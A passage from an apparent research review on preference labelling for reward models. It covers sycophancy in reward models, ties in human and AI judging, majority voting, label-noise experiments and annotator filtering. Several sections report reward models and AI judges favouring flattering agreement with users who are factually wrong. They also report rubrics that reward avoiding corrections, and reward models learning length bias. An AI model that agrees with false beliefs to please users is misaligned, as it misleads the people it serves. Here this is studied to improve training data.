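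They then tested the preference model (also called a reward model) used to train Claude 2. For 266 common misconceptions, it scored a response that convincingly agreed with the user higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the agreeing response, which was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a similar preference model, while the correction was a short text written by a person, with no explanation. Against corrections that explained the mistake, the agreeing response usually scored lower, but it scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

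Sharma and colleagues also showed crowdworkers the agreeing responses and the explained corrections. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not necessarily hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so some of their errors probably came from failing to recognise a persuasive falsehood rather than from enjoying agreement.

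*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates justified agreement from sycophancy. It used a language model to rate how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. A positive gap in this table means the preferred response was more often the more agreeable one.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable (%) | Equally agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) | Overall gap (points) | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
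|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference for agreement was stronger when the user was right about a fact than when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, which is roughly what a developer would want. Chatbot Arena had the opposite pattern, so the data don't show that people generally reward or punish flattery. These comparisons also don't control for other differences between the responses, such as length.

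This may be partly because Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own questions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest that people who wrote the prompt will favour agreement more than independent annotators do, because they are more likely to share its mistakes. The three datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right. A direct test would have the person who wrote the prompt and someone else judge the same responses.

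Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they compared the average score of 64 responses that agreed with the user to the average score of 64 that corrected the mistake. The responses that agreed scored higher on about 30–40% of prompts, which is a high error rate for questions with known answers.

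An AI judge's instructions can lead it to favor agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rules rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". An AI judge then used the rules to train a small Llama model. For 20 values, the researchers compared rules that promoted the value with rules that promoted its opposite. The trained models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the rules promoted the value and 36.9% when they promoted its opposite. The effect was small even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

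Preference labels may explain only part of the sycophancy in finished models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training, using three tests. Training on preferences increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the earlier stage, in which the models learn from example answers. This doesn't show that annotators are indifferent to flattery, because models trained on preferences may have written some of those example answers and passed on the annotators' tastes.

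## Ties, "don't know" and strength of preference

For annotators who see no winner, some annotation forms have a tie button, some have a "don't know" option, and some have neither. A tie means that the annotator judges the responses equally good, which may take as much reading as choosing a winner. "Don't know" means that the annotator can't tell, for example because both responses are proofs in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Annotators can also use either option to avoid the work.

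### The dispute over "no opinion"

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "no opinion" option. Supporters think some people have no opinion and will invent one if they are required to answer, which produces non-attitudes. Opponents think the option lets people who do have an opinion avoid working it out. Both sides expect respondents to use the option, so how often they choose it can't settle the debate. A better test is whether answers get worse without it.

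*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. The least educated respondents were most likely to choose "no opinion", as were those who put little effort into the survey. People also chose it more often on later questions, and when they could answer secretly instead of aloud. Less educated people may have fewer opinions on public issues, but that doesn't explain why "no opinion" answers were more common on later questions. Satisficing fits that pattern better.

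Krosnick and colleagues found that leaving out the "don't know" option did not make answers less stable over time or less sensitive to changes in the question that ought to matter. It should have done both if it had made people invent answers. Offering the option therefore seems to have kept some people from giving real opinions without improving the remaining answers.

This finding may not apply to every labelling task. Someone who hesitates over a question about taxes may have a view that a little thought would bring out. But an annotator who can't follow either of two proofs has no such view, so they would be guessing if forced to choose.

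The main labelling experiment on this question used an easier task. In *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), 1,007 people each labelled 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The form had three wordings, each with and without a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose the option, and Eckman and colleagues later reported that the overall distribution of labels didn't change. They conclude that offering the option didn't encourage satisficing. That seems right for these tweets, but an option that hardly anyone uses can't change the distribution much, and most people probably feel able to say whether a tweet is offensive.

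Annotators' reports of uncertainty can also be useful. Eckman and colleagues describe another project in which annotators could mark a label as uncertain. Annotators did so more often in some genres of text, and the trained model did poorly on the same genres.

### Forcing a choice

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues offered annotators six degrees of preference and a "neither response is valid" option, but no tie. They wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look harder for small differences. Even so, the preference ratings averaged to zero for 22% of the samples, which they excluded from training.

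Annotators could not enter a zero, so these zeros came from disagreement. The team averaged only the three closest scores, and discarded the task if those were more than two points apart. The average of three scores that close can round to zero only if they include both −1 and +1, so nearly all of the 22% must be pairs on which two annotators slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. Sincere differences in taste would produce that pattern, and so would guessing by annotators who saw no difference.

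The rule catches only some of the guesses. Suppose that every annotator thinks the responses are equal and picks −1 or +1 by coin flip:

| Annotators on the pair | Chance that the pair averages to zero | Chance that the dataset records a slight preference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% |

With five annotators, at least three must give the same score, and the team keeps those three. Using more annotators makes it more likely that coin-flip answers will enter the training data as a unanimous slight preference.

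When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons pick up differences that ratings miss, which is one argument for forcing a choice. Some of those preferences are probably real, but coin flips could also produce a rate of 45.5%, which weakens the argument. Agreement between annotators was only moderate before filtering, with a kappa of 0.49, and rose to 0.88 after the team removed outlying scores, disputed tasks and zeros.

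### How often people call a tie

When a form allows ties, their frequency depends heavily on the question. In PRIMEAPE, the share of ties ranged from 13.8% for overall quality to 94.6% for safety. Low effort probably doesn't explain the safety ties, because two answers to an everyday request are usually both harmless, and annotators had to write a rationale for a tie just as they did for a choice.

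Tie rates also varied between languages, although the instructions were largely the same. On naturalness, annotators called a tie on 2.5% of Hindi pairs and 95.1% of French ones. On overall quality, the rate was 2.0% in Hindi and 33.5% in Urdu. Each pair had only one label, so these gaps may come from individual annotators' habits more than from the responses.

The same person can also call a tie in one format and pick a winner in another. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students in a graduate course judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, with two students on each pair. Each student compared the two responses directly and, at a different time, rated each one from 1 to 5. If equal ratings count as a tie, students gave the same verdict in both formats in 60% of cases and picked opposite winners in 12%. In the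 other 28%, they called a tie in one format and picked a winner in the other.

Two students comparing the same pair disagreed 41% of the time, and in just over half of those cases one of them had called a tie. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a similar figure of 63% for five annotators. When both annotators picked a side, they agreed well. People seem to disagree less about which response is better than about how big a difference must be to count.

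### How often AI judges call a tie

Mikhailov and colleagues found that AI judges call ties far less often than people do. Always giving the most common human answer for each language and criterion would match the human labels 66.0% of the time. Only one of the twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better, at 68.8%. On safety in Yoruba, GPT-4o mini and two large Llama models matched people 6% of the time, because they almost always picked a winner.

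Newer judges behave similarly in *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compares versions of an answer that differ only in where an advertisement appears. Eight judges could choose either version or a tie. When asked which version they preferred overall, they called a tie on at most 4.4% of pairs. Across all the questions, GPT-5.4 called a tie in only about 3% of the cases where people had.

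One question was which version better preserved the usefulness of the rest of the answer. When the advertisement had no "sponsored" label, Gemini 3.1 Pro called a tie on 91% of pairs and GPT-5.4 on 3%. GPT-5.4 wasn't just guessing, because with labelled advertisements, where it called a tie on under 1% of pairs for this question, 86% of its verdicts stayed the same when the two versions swapped places. It may have judged an answer less useful when an advertisement came first, while Gemini may have judged only the answer's content. A low tie rate can therefore reflect how a judge interprets the question as well as a reluctance to call ties.

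AI judges can also learn to call ties. Ai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on human verdicts that included ties. For unlabelled advertisements, the share of human ties it identified rose from 22% to 53%.

Five of the six AI judges that Casu and colleagues tested tied more often than the human annotators when the judges scored each response separately and equal scores counted as a tie. The six judges' tie rates ranged from 22% to 42%, compared with 23% for the annotators. When the same judges compared responses directly under a prompt that didn't mention ties, they returned only 7 ties in 75,766 verdicts.

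*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) shows how much the judging format affects ties on the same pairs of responses. The judge tied 59.8% of the pairs when it scored each response separately and 3.9% when it compared the two directly. Direct comparison also raised its effective accuracy at choosing the better response from 60.5% to 80.6%, so the judge could detect a difference in many of the pairs it had scored as ties.

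Some published "tie rates" count inconsistent verdicts rather than judgments that two responses are equal. The rates of about 24% to 45% in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) come from verdicts that changed when the responses swapped places, which is position bias or randomness.

### How much better

Many forms also ask how strong a preference is. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the final scores cluster around the middle of the scale, with 22% at zero and 33% at "slightly better". Averaging the annotators' scores causes some of this clustering, because it moves extreme scores towards the middle and produces zeros that no annotator chose.

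The unaveraged answers that Dsouza and Kovatchev collected are more spread out. Their students saw no difference in 20% of cases, a small one in 44% and a large one in 36%. But their scale had only two degrees of preference, so "much better" had to cover everything beyond "a little better". One annotator's "much better" may also be another's "better".

AI judges can also produce many ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the judge gave two responses the same score 67% of the time, even though it could choose from 20 scores.

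Scale habits matter if a developer trains on the strength of a preference. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of doing so. Here $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and $m$ is 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" or "much better":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin version requires a larger reward gap between the two responses when the preference is stronger. The scaled version counts a "much better" label as if it appeared three times. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, ordinary Bradley-Terry training and the margin version both scored 91.5, and the scaled version scored 92.7. Preference strength seems to carry some useful information, but the scaled version also gives more influence to annotators who tend to choose the ends of the scale.

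Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models matched people moderately well on which response was better and poorly on how much better it was. The evidence is thin. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers inferred the main labels from how probable each model found the two responses. They treated the more probable response as the model's choice and the size of the difference as the strength of its preference. But a response can be improbable for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as an unusual name. When the researchers asked the models for ratings and preferences directly, the correlation with human labels was only 0.2 to 0.25 for the three larger models, and the smallest showed none. Current judges may do much better at judging both which response is better and by how much.

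### What a tie does to a reward model

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so developers have to drop ties, convert them or prevent them. Chatbot Arena's rankings have counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains. Suppose that, when annotators can call ties, Response A wins 60% of the time, Response B wins 20%, and the rest are ties:

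| Treatment of the ties | A's win rate | Estimated lead of A |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% | 1.10 |
| Count half a win for each | 70% | 0.85 |
| Force a choice, and annotators flip a coin | 70% | 0.85 |
| Force a choice, and annotators always pick B because it is longer | 60% | 0.41 |

Dropping ties also hides how rare the wins were. In PRIMEAPE, it would leave only about 5% of the safety verdicts.

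A model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 treats a tie as an outcome of its own. It adds a threshold $\eta$, and if the perceived difference between the responses is smaller than that, the evaluator can't tell them apart. With $\Delta$ now standing for A's score minus B's:

$$P(\text{A wins})=\sigma(\Delta-\eta),\qquad P(\text{tie})=\sigma(\Delta+\eta)-\sigma(\Delta-\eta)$$

The model fits the example above when $\sigma(\Delta-\eta)=0.6$ and $\sigma(\Delta+\eta)=0.8$. These give $\Delta-\eta=0.41$ and $\Delta+\eta=1.39$, so A's lead $\Delta$ is 0.90 and the threshold $\eta$ is 0.49. At this threshold, equally good responses tie 24% of the time, and responses 3 points apart tie about 5% of the time. In practice, developers estimate one threshold from many pairs.

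Recording ties helps when training the reward model. Suppose the model scores A one point above B, but an annotator considers them equal. An ordinary label moves the scores with a force of one minus the probability the model gave that label. On this scale, and with the same threshold, a recorded tie pulls the scores together with a force of 0.44. If the annotator has to choose and flips a coin, the label is equally likely to push the scores apart with a force of 0.27 or pull them together with a force of 0.73, which averages to a pull of 0.23. Forced choices still correct the reward model, but about half as strongly and with much more noise.

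This holds only if evaluators break ties at random. If they chose the longer of two equally good responses 70% of the time, a Bradley-Terry model trained on those choices would score the longer one 0.85 higher.

The practical benefit of modelling ties is less certain. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits for reward models but says the field still needs human-labelled datasets that include ties. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), which ranks algorithms by their test results, found that Davidson's tie model fitted its data significantly worse than simple rules such as splitting or dropping the ties.

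## Shared errors, pooled labels and trained reward models

Developers often collect several verdicts on the same pair of responses and use the majority verdict as the label. This works well when evaluators make mistakes independently, but it fails when most of them share a mistake, and adding more evaluators then makes the label more likely to be wrong.

### What a majority vote corrects

Suppose that each of $n$ evaluators is right with probability $p$, and that one evaluator's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. For an odd number of votes, the majority is right with probability

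$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Votes | Majority right if each vote is right 55% of the time | Majority right if a shared bias lowers this to 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The damage from a bias is easy to miss because a bias rarely affects every pair. Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time on most pairs, but only 40% of the time on the 20% of pairs where the worse response is longer. A single annotator gets 64% of all labels right and a majority vote of 101 annotators gets 80% right, so pooling appears to help. But on the pairs where the worse response is longer, pooling lowers accuracy from 40% to 2%. A second panel of 101 would not reveal the problem, because it would almost always make the same errors.

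Errors don't have to be identical to limit what pooling can do. If evaluators give scores, and any two evaluators' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then averaging $n$ scores reduces random error only as much as this many independent scores would:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, five evaluators are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and 101 are equivalent to 3.3. Adding more never raises this number above 3.4.

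### Why order fades in training and length doesn't

Most preference datasets have only one to five labels per pair, so much of the pooling happens later, when a reward model learns from thousands of different pairs. Whether a bias remains after this stage depends on whether the reward model can detect the cause of the bias in the text.

A reward model scores one response at a time and has no information about where the response appeared on the annotator's screen. If the developer randomised the order, position is also unrelated to anything in the text, so the model can't learn to reward it. The bias still shrinks the differences in score that the model learns. In the earlier example with a position bias of 1, a response that deserved a lead of 1 won 69% of the time across both orders, so a reward model would learn a lead of 0.80. A lead of 4 would shrink to about 3.6. Collecting more labels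 won't correct this shrinkage, but the better response will still get the higher score.

If response order is not randomised, position bias can carry over into the reward model. For example, if annotators favour the first response and one model's responses always come first, the reward model can learn to reward that model's recognisable style.

Every response has a length, so the reward model can always use it. If annotators overrate longer responses, the model can most easily predict their labels by scoring longer responses higher. The same applies to headings, a confident tone and agreement with the user.

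### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Pooling several AI judges helps most when they make different mistakes. In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues found that the five best judges agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.46) than with people (0.28). The difference was largest on naturalness, where the kappas were 0.47 and 0.24.

These judges also tended to be wrong on the same comparisons. They were wrong on 38% of comparisons overall, but when one was wrong, another was wrong 69% of the time. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human label contradicted it. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong together on only about 0.8% of comparisons, including those where their wrong answers differed.

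Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because some pairs are harder than others for any judge. The human labels also contain mistakes, and each pair has only one, so when five judges unanimously contradict a label, the label may be wrong. With one label per pair, the dataset also can't be used to measure how well two people would have agreed, so we don't know whether a kappa of 0.28 is low by human standards. In 57% of the unanimous errors, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie, so many of these errors reflect the judges' tendency to avoid ties rather than a preference for the wrong response.

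Voting brought little benefit. These are the scores for agreement with the human labels, out of 100:

| Evaluator | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single judge | 49.4 |
| Majority of the best five judges | 48.9 |
| Average of the same five judges, taken singly | 46.4 |
| Majority of nine judges | 46.5 |
| Majority of all twelve judges | 45.7 |

The vote of five beat its average member by 2.5 points. That gain is useful to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, but the five were chosen with hindsight, using the same human labels. Adding weaker judges lowered the score.

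Mixing judges from different companies may not make their errors more independent. Judges from the same model family agreed with each other about as much as judges from different families did (0.30 against 0.29). The exception was Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.64.

A mixed panel could still help against self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour responses from its own model family. Mikhailov and colleagues found self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points in nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related model they tested. Judges did not always favour their own family. GPT-4o mini favoured its own responses by 10 points but disfavoured those of an older GPT-4 by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own.

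### Why agreement with people can't expose a shared bias

Developers usually check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. This reveals errors that the judge makes and people don't. If people make the same error, the comparison counts the judge's error as a correct answer.

If a shared bias makes each annotator right on only 45% of a set of pairs, two annotators will agree with each other 50.5% of the time. Measured by agreement with one annotator, a perfect judge would score 45% and look worse than a second annotator, while a judge that is always wrong would score 55% and look better.

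Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, describe a more careful version of this comparison. Their test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the judge's label, and measures how much agreement within the panel changes. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which reads like kappa. If $R_h$ is the agreement of the all-human panel and $R_m$ that of the mixed one, the judge passes when

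$$R_m-R_h+0.1\,(1-R_h)>0$$

in at least 95% of the samples. The last term lets a judge increase disagreement by up to 10%. If people agree at 0.40, for example, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.34.

Real data seldom include the correct answers, so Omar and colleagues simulated datasets with known answers. They gave the people and the judge different error rates, then ran the test. With 200 items and four possible labels, it accepted 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the people and about 1% of the less accurate ones. With only two possible labels, as in a forced choice between responses, it accepted 82% of the more accurate judges.

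They then added a shared bias. For each item, they picked one wrong label in advance, and anyone who made an error chose that label half the time.

| Who has the bias | More accurate judges accepted | Less accurate judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People and the judge | 100% | 2% |
| People only | 91% | 2% |

The test still rejected nearly all the worse judges, but it also rejected 9% of the better judges when they lacked the human annotators' bias. It rejected none of the better judges when they shared that bias. Two older replacement tests had a bigger problem, accepting 18% and 9% of the worse judges when only the annotators were biased.

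This simulation covers only a mild bias. Even the least accurate people in it gave the right label at least half the time, so the right label remained the most common one. The arithmetic above shows that a test based on agreement would favour the wrong judge if a bias led most people to the wrong answer, a case the simulation doesn't cover. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with people.

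Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of real data, and 71 of 201 combinations passed when the models reasoned before answering. In 49 of those, adding the judge increased agreement. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge may be better than another human annotator. They may be right, but agreement would also increase if the judge followed the annotators' shared bias more consistently than the annotators do.

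Correct answers were available for one image-labelling dataset. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and all 36 less accurate ones failed. But people were right 94% of the time on those images, so there were few human errors for a judge to share.

The test is also uninformative when people barely agree. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but passed 62% to 92% of the time when it was below 0.05. Agreement was 0.28 on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between text responses, but only 0.04 for generated videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech, so a pass on the last two would give a developer almost no information about the judge. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

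Pooling people's labels can also hide disagreement between groups. On a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, Omar and colleagues found that four AI judges passed when the human labels came from all 123 annotators. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, and one of them also failed in two other groups. All these failures were narrow, and with 13 separate tests some could be due to chance.

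### Modelling the gap between judges and people

Maia Polo and colleagues compared AI judges with people using a statistical model meant to help developers find what a judge gets wrong, which they can't learn from a pass-or-fail result. The model can also be used to correct the judge's verdicts.

The model treats a judge's score as a hidden human score that is stretched or compressed and then adjusted for features such as length. Fitting it takes three steps:

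1. Find the probability that the judge gives to each verdict, either by reading it from the model or by running the judge many times and counting.
2. Turn those probabilities into a single score. With two possible verdicts, this is the log-odds.
3. Use a regression to find the stretch and the adjustments that best predict a set of human labels.

The developer can then work backwards from the judge's score to an estimate of the human one:

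$$\hat Z^{\text{human}}=\frac{Z^{\text{judge}}-\gamma X}{\beta}$$

For example, suppose a judge gives Response A an 80% chance of being better, which is 1.39 in log-odds. According to the regression, the judge's scores are twice as spread out as people's ($\beta=2$), and bold text, which only A has, adds 0.5 to A's score. The corrected score is (1.39 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.44, so people should prefer A 61% of the time.

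Across six judges and two benchmarks, this correction brought the judges' verdicts closer to people's in accuracy and calibration. Even correcting the spread alone, without any features, improved their predictions of human verdicts. The method needs only a small set of human labels and no access to the judge's internals.

However, the model measures every difference relative to people. If people and the judge both give long responses the same undeserved bonus, that bonus becomes part of the hidden human score, and the adjustment for length is zero. Maia Polo and colleagues intend this, and they point out that some of the differences may come from human biases rather than the judge's. To find a shared bias, researchers need evidence from outside the labels, such as pairs of responses that differ only in padding a researcher added to one of them.

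### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Wu tested how bad labels affect reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random subset of the 160,800 training pairs in the HH-RLHF dataset. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma 2 (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

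The reward margin is the average amount by which the model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. It fell by half when Wu had swapped 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the preferred response gets the higher score, changed much less:

| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost (points) | Correlation between length and score |
|---|---|---|
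| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Random swaps should have roughly this effect. If careful annotators prefer a response with probability $p$ and a share $s$ of labels is swapped, it wins with probability

$$p'=p+s(1-2p)$$

As long as $s$ is below one half, a response that should win most of the time still does, but its lead shrinks. In a perfectly fitted model, a lead of 1 would halve when 23% of labels were swapped, and a lead of 3 would halve at 15%. DeBERTa's 16.3% falls within this range. Gemma's 32.6% doesn't, because swapping 25% of labels should cut any lead by at least half. Something else about the training, or about the curve that Wu fitted to the margins, must have contributed.

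A reward model's preferences can change on many pairs even when its accuracy barely falls. When 10% of the training labels were swapped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by less than a point, but its preference differed from the clean model's on 11% of test pairs. Pairs that the model newly got right offset most of its new mistakes. Two models trained on the same clean labels would also disagree on some pairs, so the swaps don't account for every reversal.

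Wu concludes that developers who monitor only accuracy would miss the corruption. Random errors might be easier to notice in practice, because a developer's test labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels. If 30% of the test labels had also been swapped, DeBERTa's measured accuracy would have dropped from about 63% to roughly 55%. But the developer would not know whether the cause was bad labels or difficult pairs.

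Serious errors go unnoticed in real datasets. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings. People found the bug months after release, when they inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Errors on close pairs, and picking the best of many

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, while swapping them on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it for both kinds of model. DeBERTa's preference changed on 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second, close to the 44% when half of all labels were swapped at random.

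If this result holds up, it is bad news, because people are most likely to guess or follow a superficial cue when two responses are close. Wu's explanation is that the model learns most from close pairs. The loss function gives some reason to doubt this, since a wrong label on a clear pair conflicts more with the model's prediction and so changes its scores more. The result needs replication on other datasets, including some with real annotators' errors.

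To see how bad labels affect the final output, Wu had a small language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and a clean reward model then scored that choice. The clean model's own choices scored 0.335 higher than a random response, while those of a reward model trained with half its labels swapped scored no higher. The scores that the mislabelled model gave its own choices still rose with the number of candidates, as the highest score always does when there are more to choose from, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the output was improving.

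The clean model has an advantage in this test because a clean model also provides the standard. More importantly, "clean" only means that Wu added no errors to the original labels. HH-RLHF's researchers agreed with its annotators on only about 63% of pairs, and the standard includes any bias in those labels.

### What the length correlations show

Wu suggests that reward models rely more on superficial features as their labels get worse. The correlation between length and score partly supports this, rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Length then accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores, up from about 3%. A simple feature such as length may be easier to learn from noisy labels than the quality of an argument.

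The paper describes a larger increase, from 0.16 to 0.39, but the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, and the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their ranks. With half of the labels swapped, the Pearson correlation was 0.15, slightly lower than at the start.

Labels that are half wrong at random contain no information about which response people preferred, so the model can't have learned the ordering behind the 0.39 rank correlation from annotators' taste for long answers. The ordering probably comes from the network itself or from chance patterns in training.

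These correlations also cover responses to different prompts. Bradley-Terry training only compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how scores for one prompt should compare with scores for another. If a reward model gives higher scores on prompts that call for long answers, length and score will be correlated even if the model has no preference for longer answers to the same prompt. Comparing length and score within each pair would be a better test.

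### Random mistakes and mistakes in one direction

The main limit of Wu's experiments is that people don't make mistakes by swapping labels at random. Suppose every pair contains one response that deserves a lead of 1, and the better response is the longer one in half of the pairs. In one dataset, 20% of labels are swapped at random. In the other, 20% are also wrong, but only because annotators chose the longer response where a careful annotator would have chosen the shorter one. The reward model can learn both quality and length.

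| | Random mistakes | Mistakes towards the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Labels changed | 20% | 20% |
| Learned advantage of the better response | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Learned advantage of the longer response | 0 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy on new labels with the same kind of mistakes | 64% | 70% |
| Accuracy on careful labels | 73% | 50% |

A reward model trained on labels with random mistakes still ranks every pair correctly, but one trained on labels biased toward length always picks the longer response, because it learned to weight length more than quality. The biased model still looks better if the developer tests it on labels from the same annotators, because those labels contain the same error.

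Wu's results fit the first column. With more randomly swapped labels, the share of test pairs that DeBERTa predicted confidently and correctly fell from 39% to almost none, but the share it predicted confidently and wrongly did not rise. Labels with a consistent bias could produce confident mistakes, so the share of swapped labels at which Wu's models still performed well is not a safe limit for biased labels from real annotators.

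### Removing inconsistent annotators

If some annotators produce much of the error, a developer could remove them before pooling the labels. The effect depends on how the developer identifies them. Ghafouri and colleagues filtered annotators by consistency in the PluriHarms harm ratings, which changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

They didn't use repeated questions for this. They used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme:

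$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance for a random set of that annotator's ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings of unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half did, and annotators' inconsistency correlated with their average rating at −0.65.

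To test the effect on majority votes, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted each rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half, compared with drawing from everyone. The 18.6% may combine these two counts, in which case removing the inconsistent half changes only about 11% of verdicts. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13 that the abstract suggests.

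The ceiling of the rating scale may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Suppose two annotators rank prompts identically, but the stricter one rates every prompt 30 points higher, up to the limit of 100. On five dangerous prompts, the lenient annotator gives 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the strict one gives 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. Because of the limit, the strict annotator's ratings have less than a third of the variance of the lenient one's.

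Dividing by each annotator's own baseline removes only some of this effect. Suppose the lenient annotator rates five milder prompts from 0 to 40, and the strict one rates them from 30 to 70. For the dangerous theme, the ratio is 0.24 for the lenient annotator and 0.10 for the strict one. For the mild theme, the ratios are 0.24 and 0.32, so the two annotators' averages are close, at 0.24 and 0.21. The ceiling therefore matters most if severe prompts dominate the themes. Lenient annotators' ratings can also be limited by the bottom of the scale, which would make them look consistent too. Repeating the analysis on prompts with ratings near the middle would show how much of the correlation remains.

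A more basic problem with treating a low ratio as a sign of quality is that prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. One PluriHarms prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a cat, and another asks for a graphic account of its injuries over several days. An annotator who distinguishes between them looks less consistent than one who gives 100 to everything involving animal abuse. Survey researchers would suspect the second annotator of non-differentiation, a common sign of low effort. Filtering by this ratio could therefore keep some careless annotators, remove some careful ones and make the pooled labels stricter.

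The changed verdicts show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. To find out, researchers could train one model on all the ratings and another on the filtered ones, then compare both models' scores with the judgments of experts who had time to consider each prompt.

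## Designing the task for people and for AI judges

Developers can filter annotators and correct scores only after paying for the labels, but they can also design the task so that it produces fewer bad labels in the first place. Most of the methods for people come from questionnaire research, and most experiments on AI judges include no people, so a method that works for one group may not work for the other.

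### Checks on annotators

Eckman and colleagues recommend several measures that survey researchers use against misunderstanding and low effort.

| Measure | What it acts on | Main cost | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording, with definitions inside the question | Misunderstanding | Drafting time | Surveys |
| Pilot interviews and a small trial run | Questions that people read in different ways | Weeks of preparation | Surveys |
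| Qualification quiz | Annotators who don't understand the task | A few items per person | Common practice in labelling |
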